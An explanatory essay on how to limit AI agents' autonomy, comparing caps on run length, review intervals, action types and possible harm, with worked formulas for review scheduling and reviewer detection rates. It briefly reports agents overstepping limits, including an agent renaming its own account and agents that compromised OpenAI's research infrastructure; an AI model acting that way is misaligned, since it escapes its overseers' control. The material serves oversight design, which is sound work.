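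Restoring a saved state can also bring back the original mistake. If the agent misread its instructions at step 5 and returns to step 20, the misreading is still in its context. Even if it goes back far enough, the same model with the same context will often make the same plan again. The agent's note is meant to prevent this, and without it GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 88% to 51%. But the agent writes the note itself, so the note may carry a wrong diagnosis back to the restored state. In a test by Zhuang and colleagues that started from 50 failed runs, agents that could return to a saved state completed 30%, compared with 8% for agents that carried on.

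### Which errors remain

The simplest calculation of compounding error assumes that each step builds on the agent's existing picture of its environment, that the error rate is fixed, and that nothing repairs a mistake. When the agent looks at its environment again, it no longer relies on its earlier picture for the facts it rereads. Voting lowers the error rate. A checked belief record lets the agent repair its beliefs, and a saved state lets it repair its files as well.

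Unrecoverable errors still limit long runs. With the rates used earlier for an agent that can repair its work, doubling the repair rate raises the share of runs on track after 1,000 steps only from 33% to 35%. Making half of the unrecoverable errors repairable raises it to 55%. Saved states could do this for an agent that works mainly on files, but they would help much less for one that mostly sends messages and payments.

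None of the methods reliably corrects a misunderstanding present from the start, or a false belief that nothing the agent reads contradicts. For example, an agent that has misread which supplier to use can look up the wrong company's price accurately, keep a consistent record of the order, and vote unanimously to place it.

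## Deciding whether task length is the right limit on autonomy

Correcting an agent during a run doesn't fix every error, so someone outside the run still has to limit what the agent can do before a check. The most obvious limit is length, such as ten steps or an hour. A rule can also limit the interval between review points, the kinds of action the agent may take, or the total harm it could do before anyone checks.

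### Four limits on one database migration

Suppose a company uses an agent to move two million customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent has to write conversion scripts, test them on a copy, convert the real records, switch the company's website to the new database, and delete the old one. This work would take an engineer about 40 hours, and it takes the agent 5 hours and 600 actions.

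A rule on *total length* might end the run after two hours. A rule on the *interval* might require a review every 50 actions and let the run continue as long as it passes. A rule on *action type* might let the agent read the old database and write to the new one, but require approval before it deletes anything or switches the website over. A rule on *possible harm* starts from the loss the company can accept. If a wrong record costs $2 to repair and the company can accept a $20,000 loss, someone has to check the work before the agent could have damaged more than 10,000 records.

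Now suppose the agent makes two errors. Ten minutes into the run, it deletes a full backup to free disk space because it mistakes the backup for an old test file. Later, its conversion script swaps day and month wherever the result is still a valid date, so 3 April becomes 4 March.

| Rule | Deleted backup | Swapped dates |
|---|---|---|
| End the run after 2 hours | Not prevented | Copying stops at 2 hours, however many records are wrong |
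| Review every 50 actions | Found afterwards, if the reviewer looks for it | Found at the next review, if the reviewer compares records |
| No deletion or switch-over without approval | Prevented, if the approver recognises the file | Not prevented |
| Check before $20,000 of damage is possible | Prevented, if the estimate covers backups | Limited to 10,000 records |

The harm rule deals with both mistakes, but it is the hardest to apply because somebody has to estimate what each action could damage. The agent's own estimate is no help, since the agent believed it was deleting a test file. In practice, a company would enforce the rule through permissions and caps on how many records one action can change.

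The length rule does worst. It may also interrupt the agent when the two hours are up, halfway through the copying, with some customers in each database.

### The case for a length limit

A length limit is the easiest of the four to enforce and audit. A counter outside the agent can stop the run, and an auditor can check the log to see whether it did. The limit also doesn't require people to agree on which actions are dangerous or how much harm a wrong record does.

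This simplicity applies to steps and clock time, but not to human working time, which somebody has to estimate. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users of its coding agent, Codex, requested at least one task in May that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated these times from the transcripts, and OpenAI describes the estimates as directional rather than exact. Someone setting a limit in advance would have even less information, because there would be no transcript yet.

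A length limit also doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs. An agent with a false belief can take hundreds of sensible-looking steps, and the limit will still stop it, though perhaps too late. In the run where an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", both harmful changes came within roughly the first 17 of 98 actions. A cap of 20 actions would have prevented most of the pointless waiting but neither harmful change.

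Unusual length is still a useful warning sign. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. A cap at twice the expected number of operations would stop such a run at 40 and should rarely affect one that is going well.

The best argument for a length limit is that it can bound the damage even when nobody knows how reliable the agent is:

worst possible harm ≤ number of actions × most harm one action can do

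If the software lets each action change at most 100 records, then 100 actions can damage at most 10,000. Without that cap, limiting the number of actions guarantees almost nothing, because a single database command can change all two million records.

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, which also supports a length limit, since shorter tasks should mean fewer failures. Longer tasks also require more human help even when agents succeed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on its researchers' successful tasks from the previous six months. Among those that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had involved at least one human intervention. But the type of work can matter more than its length, as in the OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reported, and a success rate doesn't measure how much harm a failure does.

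### The case against a length limit

A length limit is easy to misread unless it specifies human working time or clock time. An eight-hour limit would forbid the 40-hour migration if it meant human working time, but allow it if it meant clock time, because the agent finishes in five hours. Stating the unit solves this problem, but the other objections are harder to answer.

Harm doesn't grow steadily with task length. A two-minute deletion can do more damage than a week of reading. Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be working. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough and useful mainly for comparison, but they show that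 an agent can work very independently without being able to do much harm.

Reading can still cause harm, however. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 69% of the deployed agents in its survey retrieve confidential data. An agent that can also send messages could leak that data in a single message. Limiting what the agent may send would reduce this risk much more than limiting how long it may read.

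Another objection is that correction weakens the link between length and error, because an agent that keeps repairing its mistakes can stay as close to on track in a long run as in a shorter one. This is true of agents that have shown they can recover, but many can't. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs they studied. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Even an agent that recovers well makes more mistakes in a longer run, and some may be permanent. For an untested agent, it is safer to assume that errors will accumulate.

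Users can also get around a length limit by splitting the task. Under a two-hour cap, three runs could complete the five-hour migration, with each later run starting from the previous run's notes. If the agent notes that the conversion script is tested and correct, the date error passes into the next run without anyone checking the work in between.

Running agents in parallel creates the same loophole. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how long Codex worked for OpenAI's employees. On a day in June, the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours in total, while agents for an employee at the 99th percentile ran for about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working round the clock. A two-hour cap on each run wouldn't reduce this total if users started more runs.

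The company can close the loophole by counting all runs that work on the same database towards one limit, and resetting the count only after an independent check. The rule then limits the interval between checks instead of the length of the task. This restricts how much work can build on an unchecked belief, which is what matters for compounding error. A cap on total length, set well above the expected length, is still worth having to stop runs that have gone astray.

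### What companies do

Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners about how many steps their deployed agents take before a person intervenes. Of the 60 who answered, 68% said at most ten, and 47% said fewer than five. Their systems were in regular use or pilot trials between July and October 2025. The 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. It may not describe companies today, because the respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and the models were those of 2025.

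The survey counted steps between interventions, not the length of the whole task. An agent could take ten steps, wait for a person and then take ten more. In interviews with 20 teams, the main reasons given for limiting steps were the difficulty of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's plans, and the need for a quick response.

The same teams also limited what their agents could do. One agent that investigates software incidents can write bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Some agents with write access work in an isolated copy, where a program checks their changes before they reach the live system. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agent a predefined sequence of tasks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it could do so because the agent's mistakes were confined to an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests.

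Developers of coding agents allow much longer runs. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour Codex run and proposes limiting agents with a "behavioral envelope", a written specification of what an application's agents may do and where they must stop for human input. Separate software enforces it, so the limits don't depend on the agents' self-restraint. The envelope can only exclude dangers its designers thought of, although a list of permitted actions is safer in this respect than a list of forbidden ones.

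Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Among Anthropic's customers, however, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Checking every action becomes impractical as tasks grow, so people may oversee agents least on the tasks where errors can build up most.

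Anthropic therefore argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, saying they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and has an interest in this conclusion, but its data offer some support. Only about one in 125 of the actions it examined (0.8%) appeared irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would interrupt an average agent far less often than a review every ten steps. But agents differ widely, and one that writes to customers might take an irreversible action every few minutes. Claude also had to judge whether each action was irreversible without seeing the whole run.

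In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran the software environments for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also expanded its monitoring and paused one kind of training for its latest models. The measures it describes do not include shorter runs.

### What laws and guidance require

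International guidance takes a similar approach. After a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principle on human oversight calls for people to make decisions at defined points in a run, with oversight matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Developers should use evidence of an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. Another principle requires that people can pause, redirect or stop an agent at any time and reverse its actions, and that the agent can't interfere with these controls.

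In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that an agent should be allowed to do more only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that people can detect its failures and that the system can recover safely. The evidence also has to concern the same kind of action. Correctly updating 500 records on a test copy is little evidence that the migration agent will recognise a live backup. A good record with one model may not carry over to the next either. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept using older models because newer ones could break their agents' workflows.

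The main laws and standards don't limit how long an agent can run. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it and can override or reverse its output, although the Act's duties for such systems take effect in stages. Singapore's official guidance on agents recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions, when an agent behaves unusually, and at boundaries users have set. Chinese guidance recommends circuit breakers and one-click control in highly autonomous systems. None of these sets a maximum running time or number of steps, and neither does ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. Rules for particular industries may still do so.

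Under the Singaporean guidance, a run that takes four times as long as expected could count as unusual behaviour. Its length would then be a reason to look at the run, but would not itself be the limit on autonomy.

### Choosing the limit that should bind

The choice depends mainly on whether the company can undo the agent's work and whether it can easily check the result without relying on the agent. A more capable agent's work is not always easier to check. Zhu and Cai note that the work of a narrow coding agent, which comes with tests and a record of every change, may be easier to check than that of a stronger model that clicks through an online account.

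| Can the company undo the work? | Can it easily check the result? | Limit that should bind | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Length, with a check at the end | Writing scripts and testing them on a copy |
| Yes | No | Interval | Merging duplicate customers on the copy |
| Only for a time | Yes or no | Interval, short enough to leave time to undo the work | Running the website on the new database while the old one is still usable |
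| No | Yes | Action type: approval after an automatic check | Deleting the old database once every record matches |
| No | No | Action type: the agent drafts and a person acts | Emailing customers about changes to their accounts |

In the first row, a mistake wastes little more than computing time, so the length limit only has to prevent that waste. Merging duplicates needs earlier checks because deciding whether two records belong to the same person takes judgement, and a reviewer can examine a small batch more carefully than two million finished records. The limit on possible harm, which has no row of its own, helps determine how large a batch can be before someone has to check it.

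The company should apply the table to each stage of the task separately, and judge each stage by what the agent's permissions allow, not by what the agent is supposed to do. Testing on a copy belongs in the first row only if the agent can't reach anything else. The agent that deleted the backup only had to write and test scripts, but it had permission to delete live files. Without that permission, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

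## Setting the limit and placing the reviews

When a company can undo an agent's work but can't easily check the result at the end, the interval between reviews is the limit that should bind. The company can calculate that interval from a few figures about its own agent and reviewers, and the same figures later show whether to change it. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Define what counts as a failure and what counts as harm.
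2. Log the deployment's own faults per hour of running time.
3. Set a harm budget, the most harm the company will accept.
4. Choose the interval between reviews.
5. Add reviews before irreversible actions and at other risky moments.
6. Test how many faults the reviewers catch.
7. Widen or narrow the limit as evidence builds up.

In this example, a purchasing agent compares suppliers' offers and prepares orders. Each review takes 6 minutes, during which the agent waits. A fault arises on average once every 600 minutes of running, and when a reviewer finds one, the agent redoes everything since the previous review. These figures are invented, and a company would replace them with its own.

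### Counting faults and setting a harm budget

A *fault* is the wrong decision or false belief that makes a run go wrong, such as relying on an outdated price list. A *failure* is finished work that doesn't meet the requirements, and *harm* is the loss that results, such as money spent on the wrong goods. The company should write down these definitions before looking at any results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a mistake didn't count.

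The log should count only the agent's working time. It should date each fault from the step where it entered, which may be long before anyone noticed it. The purchasing agent's rate might come from 10 faults in 6,000 minutes, an average gap of 600 minutes. With so few faults, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 330 to 1,250 minutes. The log also includes only the faults that someone found. If half of all faults were never found, the estimated average gap would be 300 minutes.

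How to set a harm budget depends on how the harm arises. Some harm grows until someone stops it. Suppose the agent runs for 100 hours a month, so it commits about ten faults, and each fault wastes $4 a minute until a reviewer finds it. If a reviewer checks the work every *T* minutes and catches every fault, a fault lasts *T*/2 minutes on average. The monthly loss is 10 × *T*/2 × $4, or $20 × *T*, so a budget of $600 a month allows 30 minutes between reviews.

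Other harm happens all at once, as when an agent pays a fraudulent invoice. Here the company can limit the probability of a harmful fault between reviews, for example to 1%.

### Choosing the interval

Suppose first that the orders are only drafts, so a fault costs nothing but time. If a review takes *C* minutes and comes after every *T* minutes of running, reviewing takes C/T minutes for each minute of running. If faults arise every μ minutes on average, the chance of one in a given interval is about T/μ, and redoing the interval takes *T* minutes. For each minute of running, the company therefore loses

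C/T + T/μ

minutes. Longer intervals reduce the time spent on reviews but increase the time spent redoing work. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at

T = √(Cμ) = √(6 × 600) = 60 minutes

Operators of large computers face a similar choice when they decide how often to save the state of a long calculation. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) starts from Young's formula, √(2Cμ), which would give 85 minutes here. The formula assumes crashes, which operators notice immediately, so on average a crash wastes only half an interval. A purchasing agent's fault goes unnoticed until a review, so the agent has to redo the whole interval and the factor of 2 disappears.

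Now suppose that the agent sends the orders itself and that every fault causes harm. If faults arise at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in *T* minutes is 1 − e^(−T/μ). Keeping this below 1% requires

T < −600 × ln(0.99) ≈ 6 minutes

| Interval | Reviewing, per hour of running | Redoing work, per hour of running | Chance of a fault in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 1.0% |
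| 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 4.9% |
| 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 9.5% |
| 120 minutes | 3 minutes | 12 minutes | 18.1% |

The answers differ tenfold because they are based on different judgments of how bad a fault is. A 60-minute interval allows a nearly 10% chance of a fault, because occasionally redoing an hour's work takes less time than reviewing more often. The 1% cap is set without considering review time, even though reviewing every 6 minutes takes as long as the work itself.

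Errors in the fault log also matter more when the interval is set to meet the harm cap than when it is set to save time. If the true gap between faults is between 330 and 1,250 minutes, the interval that saves the most time is between 44 and 87 minutes, and choosing 60 wastes little extra time in either case. The interval that meets the 1% cap is proportional to the gap, so it could be anywhere from 3 to 13 minutes. A company with a short log should be cautious and use the low end of that range.

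A cap on the chance of harm per interval doesn't reduce the number of faults, however. The agent still commits one every 600 minutes on average, no matter how often it is reviewed. More frequent reviews limit how much later work depends on a fault, but they can't prevent immediate harm. It is often better to make fewer faults harmful. If the company withdraws the agent's permission to make payments, and only one fault in ten can then do harm, a harmful fault arises every 6,000 minutes on average and the same 1% cap allows 60 minutes between reviews.

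### Why the first reviews should come early

A single interval for the whole run assumes that faults are equally likely at any time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) present a model, first released in October 2025, in which each step can have its own chance of error. They based it on watching eight people supervise commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, these users typically searched from the start of the run for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

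For each possible next check, the model adds up the expected time for checking, finding an error, redoing the work and completing the remaining steps. It weights each possible position of the first error by its probability. It then works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest total expected time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the model used an assumed accuracy of between 87.5% and 93% per step. Participants did each kind of task twice, once checking only at the end and once also checking at points set by the model. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Participants spent more time on checks in total, but the agents had less work to redo.

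Intermediate checks reduced the task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

The 13.5% figure overstates the benefit of intermediate checks, because all the runs compared contained an error. At the accuracies the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and in those an extra check only adds time. The researchers also assumed that users recognise an error when they check for it, but participants in the preliminary study failed to do so in 5 of 40 trials.

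A check soon after a fault saves the most work when the fault comes early in the run. If a fault enters at step 9 of a 50-step run, a check at step 10 leaves two steps to redo, while a check at the end leaves 42. If the fault enters at step 45, even a check at the end leaves only six. Early faults seem to be common, since the decisive mistakes in failed runs typically came in the first third, although a company should see whether the same is true in its own log.

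If the fault rate changes during a run, the interval formula applies to each part separately. Suppose the purchasing agent commits a fault every 150 minutes during its first hour and every 2,400 minutes after that. The best interval is then √(6 × 150) = 30 minutes in the first hour and √(6 × 2,400) = 120 minutes afterward.

A review takes the least effort before the agent has started work. In 13 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error arose during task setup, mostly because a managing agent passed on a garbled or different task. They judged that a statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, could have caught the error in 67% of the runs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system that prompts an agent to look for ambiguities in a plan before carrying it out. If an important choice is unresolved, the agent has to ask the user before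 starting any work that depends on the answer.

### Reviews triggered by events

A fixed review schedule works even when nothing in a run looks wrong, but it takes as much of reviewers' time on smooth runs as on troubled ones. One refinement is for the agent to request a review when it is unsure. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats this decision as a comparison between the expected cost of an error and the cost of a review. If a wrong order would cost $200 and a review costs $5 in staff time, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error exceeds 2.5%.

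This requires a good estimate of the chance of error, and an agent's stated confidence is a weak one. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 agent systems audit 750 medical cases and state their confidence in each verdict. Depending on the system, confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct verdict than for a randomly chosen wrong one 56% to 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Act or Escalate?* also found that models differ substantially in how readily they hand a decision to a person, so a threshold may need to be reset when the model is replaced.

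A mismatch between what the agent believes and what it observes is a more direct warning. For example, a program can compare the total on each order with the total in the supplier's confirmation and call a reviewer if they differ. Most failed runs contained such contradictions, which the agents ignored. Wang and colleagues estimated from logs that an independent judge who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and that rechecking beliefs against the environment could have caught it in 43%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place. In 28% of the runs, there was no contradicting evidence for a mismatch trigger to detect.

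Even a good mismatch trigger therefore changes the review schedule only moderately. Suppose one catches half of the purchasing agent's faults as soon as they occur. The remaining faults arise once every 1,200 minutes, so the best fixed interval between reviews rises from 60 to 85 minutes, and the time lost falls from 12 to about 8.5 minutes per hour of running. But each false alarm leads to a 6-minute review, so one false alarm every two hours would cancel nearly all of the time saved.

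Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, combine scheduled reviews with requests from the agent. Requests deal with problems the agent recognises, and scheduled reviews, carried out by an LLM, can find those it overlooks. If the run looks sound, the reviewer rates the urgency of the next review as a number ρ between 0 and 1. The next review then comes after

L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

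steps, where L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest intervals allowed. With limits of 5 and 25 steps, an urgency of 0.8 gives 9 steps. The full method raised average success by up to 6.6 percentage points over the alternatives, but it also returns the agent to earlier states and keeps lessons from failed attempts, so the timing of reviews may explain only part of the gain. A company that uses this formula should keep L_max within its harm budget, because a reviewer who overlooks a fault will probably also rate the next review as less urgent.

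Irreversible actions need a review whatever the schedule and however confident the agent is. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should ask a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Irreversible actions can be hard to recognise. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single click can confirm a destructive operation. The company should therefore decide which actions need review by their consequences, such as money leaving an account, and enforce the reviews in the system that carries out the actions.

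Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that reviews get worse when approval requests become too frequent or rushed. The purchasing agent can avoid this by keeping its orders as drafts and sending them in a batch after each scheduled review, so that the same review also covers approval of the orders.

### How many faults reviewers catch

The calculations so far assume that a review finds every fault. Suppose instead that each review catches a share *d* of the faults present. A fault that enters at a random point in an interval waits T/2 minutes on average for the next review. Catching it takes 1/d reviews on average, so it survives for another 1/d − 1 intervals. On average it lasts

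T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

With reviews every 60 minutes, a fault lasts an average of 30 minutes if reviewers catch everything and 90 minutes if they catch half. If they catch half, staying within the budget of $600 a month would require reviews every 10 minutes instead of every 30.

A detection rate of one half may be optimistic for faults that are hard to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants corrected 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate was 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. At a detection rate of 39%, a fault in the purchasing agent's work would last about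 two hours.

Participants went beyond the compulsory automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they ran only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example. Only 35 cases included a check that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant misread the result. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds, which a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed. A review should therefore specify what to test, based on the kinds of fault in the company's log.

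Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't help much. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

An average detection rate also hides differences between faults. In this study, the rate ranged from 8% for the hardest task to 75% for the easiest. Suppose half of the purchasing agent's faults each have an 8% chance of being caught at a review, and the other half each have a 75% chance. With hourly reviews, using the average rate of about 42% gives an average fault duration of 115 minutes, but the true average is 385 minutes because the hard-to-find faults survive many reviews. The study used planted defects in low-stakes tasks, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere, but using an average rate underestimates how long faults last wherever some are much harder to spot than others.

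Interviews with professional developers suggest similar weaknesses. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) covers 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many skimmed the output, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. Some checked least when the code used a library they didn't know, and trusted the agent instead. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so these habits may not be typical of developers today.

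The medical audits show how much human review a reliability target can require. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To support a target of 76%, people had to review the 39.2% of cases in which GPT-5.4 was least confident, but only 29.6% for Sonnet 5, whose confidence was a better guide to its errors. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of cases correctly, but didn't measure their accuracy. GPT-5.4 would no longer meet the target if reviewers resolved fewer than about 80% correctly, and Sonnet 5 would no longer meet it if they resolved fewer than 68%.

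The purchasing agent's batches are even more sensitive to the quality of review. With hourly batches and a reviewer who catches half of the faults, about 9% of batches would go out with a fault, partly because a missed fault carries over into the next batch. To keep that share below 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 90% of faults, or the company would have to go back to reviews every 6 minutes.

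A slower review may be worth the extra time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Suppose a 6-minute review catches 50% of faults and a 12-minute review catches 90%. When reviews can miss faults, the agent redoes T/d minutes of work per fault, and the best interval becomes √(Cμd), which is 42 minutes for the short review and 80 for the long one. The company loses about 17 or 18 minutes per hour of running either way, but a fault lasts 49 minutes on average with the long review and 64 with the short one.

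The company can measure its own detection rate by planting faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The company might plant 40 wrong orders, with a safeguard to stop any from going out. If reviewers catch 20, the true rate probably lies between 34% and 66%. Reviewers should have their normal workload during the test, because giving them plenty of time would overstate the rate. The same source recommends limiting each reviewer's load. Ten purchasing agents with hourly reviews would take up a reviewer's entire day.

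Automated reviewers also need testing. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) built a system in which one company's AI reviews the work of another's. The reviewer reported substantial findings in 8 of 20 trial cases. Tests with deliberate faults showed that the surrounding software had accepted reviews of cut-off text as complete. They later showed that it had also counted a review that ended in an error. The company should check that the agent stops when a review fails or doesn't happen.

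Because reviews miss some faults, the latest saved state may already contain one. If each review catches half of the faults, the company must keep the last seven saved states to have a 99% chance that at least one is older than the fault.

### When to allow a longer interval

The 299 successes in a row needed to show a 99% success rate come from a general rule. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of completing *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

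p = 3/n

which is the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean runs, with 95% confidence. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the company would then need about 475 runs in total, with no further failures, to support 1%.

An agent needs a failure rate well below the target to pass reliably. With a true failure rate of 1%, it has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, while at 0.1% the chance is 74%. If every fault counts as a failure, the purchasing agent has almost no chance of passing, because 300 hourly intervals would contain about 30 faults. It would need to make fewer faults or have less power to do harm before a longer interval could be justified.

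The record also has to meet several conditions:

- *The checks must be able to find failures.* If they detect only half, 300 apparently clean runs support a rate of 2%, and the company needs 600 to support 1%.
- *The runs must be as long as the proposed interval.* Clean one-hour runs say little about the second hour if the hazard rate rises. The company can try two-hour intervals on work it can still undo, such as draft orders, and start a new count.
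- *The runs must be independent.* Chatrath and colleagues don't count repeated runs of the same case as new evidence. In the same way, 300 orders based on one price list are closer to one test than to 300.
- *The company must fix the rule before it sees the results.* Chatrath and colleagues set each system's confidence threshold on half of their cases and tested it on the other half. The model GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% against the 76% target, but the lower confidence bound was only 72.5%, so it didn't qualify.

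After a model update, the company restarts the count from zero and returns to the original, cautious interval. Chatrath and colleagues require new runs after any material change to the agent, its tools, its environment or the mix of tasks. If only the reliability target or the cost of a review changes, the company can recalculate from its existing records. A new type of task needs its own count, but the record for the old tasks remains valid.

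Zhou and colleagues suggest a gentler method, in which the model starts from benchmark results and adjusts its estimate of each step's accuracy after every success or failure. This method suits an interval meant to save time, since a wrong estimate wastes only minutes, but it is risky for a limit meant to prevent harm. Chen and colleagues also note that interfaces and tools change after an agent's release. A company may not hear of these changes, so it should regularly rerun a fixed set of test orders.

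The company should be much quicker to narrow the limit than to widen it. After a harmful fault, it should return to the previous interval at once and find the cause before it starts counting again.

### Signs that the limit is wrong

The clearest sign that reviews are failing is that people approve work without reading it, as when a batch takes 6 minutes to check but the log shows approvals after 10 seconds. Another sign is that reviewers miss faults planted to test them. Often the cause is that reviewers have too much to check, though the usual response is to ask them to be more careful. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after every correction they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. Showing reviewers exactly what has changed since the last review would reduce that work.

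Another sign is that suppliers or accountants, rather than the reviewers, find the faults. If 12 of 20 known faults were found only after delivery, reviewers caught at most 40%. The company should check when each of these faults arose. If a fault was present at a review, the reviewers need better tests or more time. If it arose and caused damage between two reviews, the interval was too long or the action should have required approval.

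If users are splitting tasks to get around a cap, the log will contain series of runs that each end just below it. The developers in the interviews split tasks for a good reason, to test each part separately. But when many users split tasks to avoid a review, the cap is probably too short for the work, and a longer interval with a proper review at the end would be safer.
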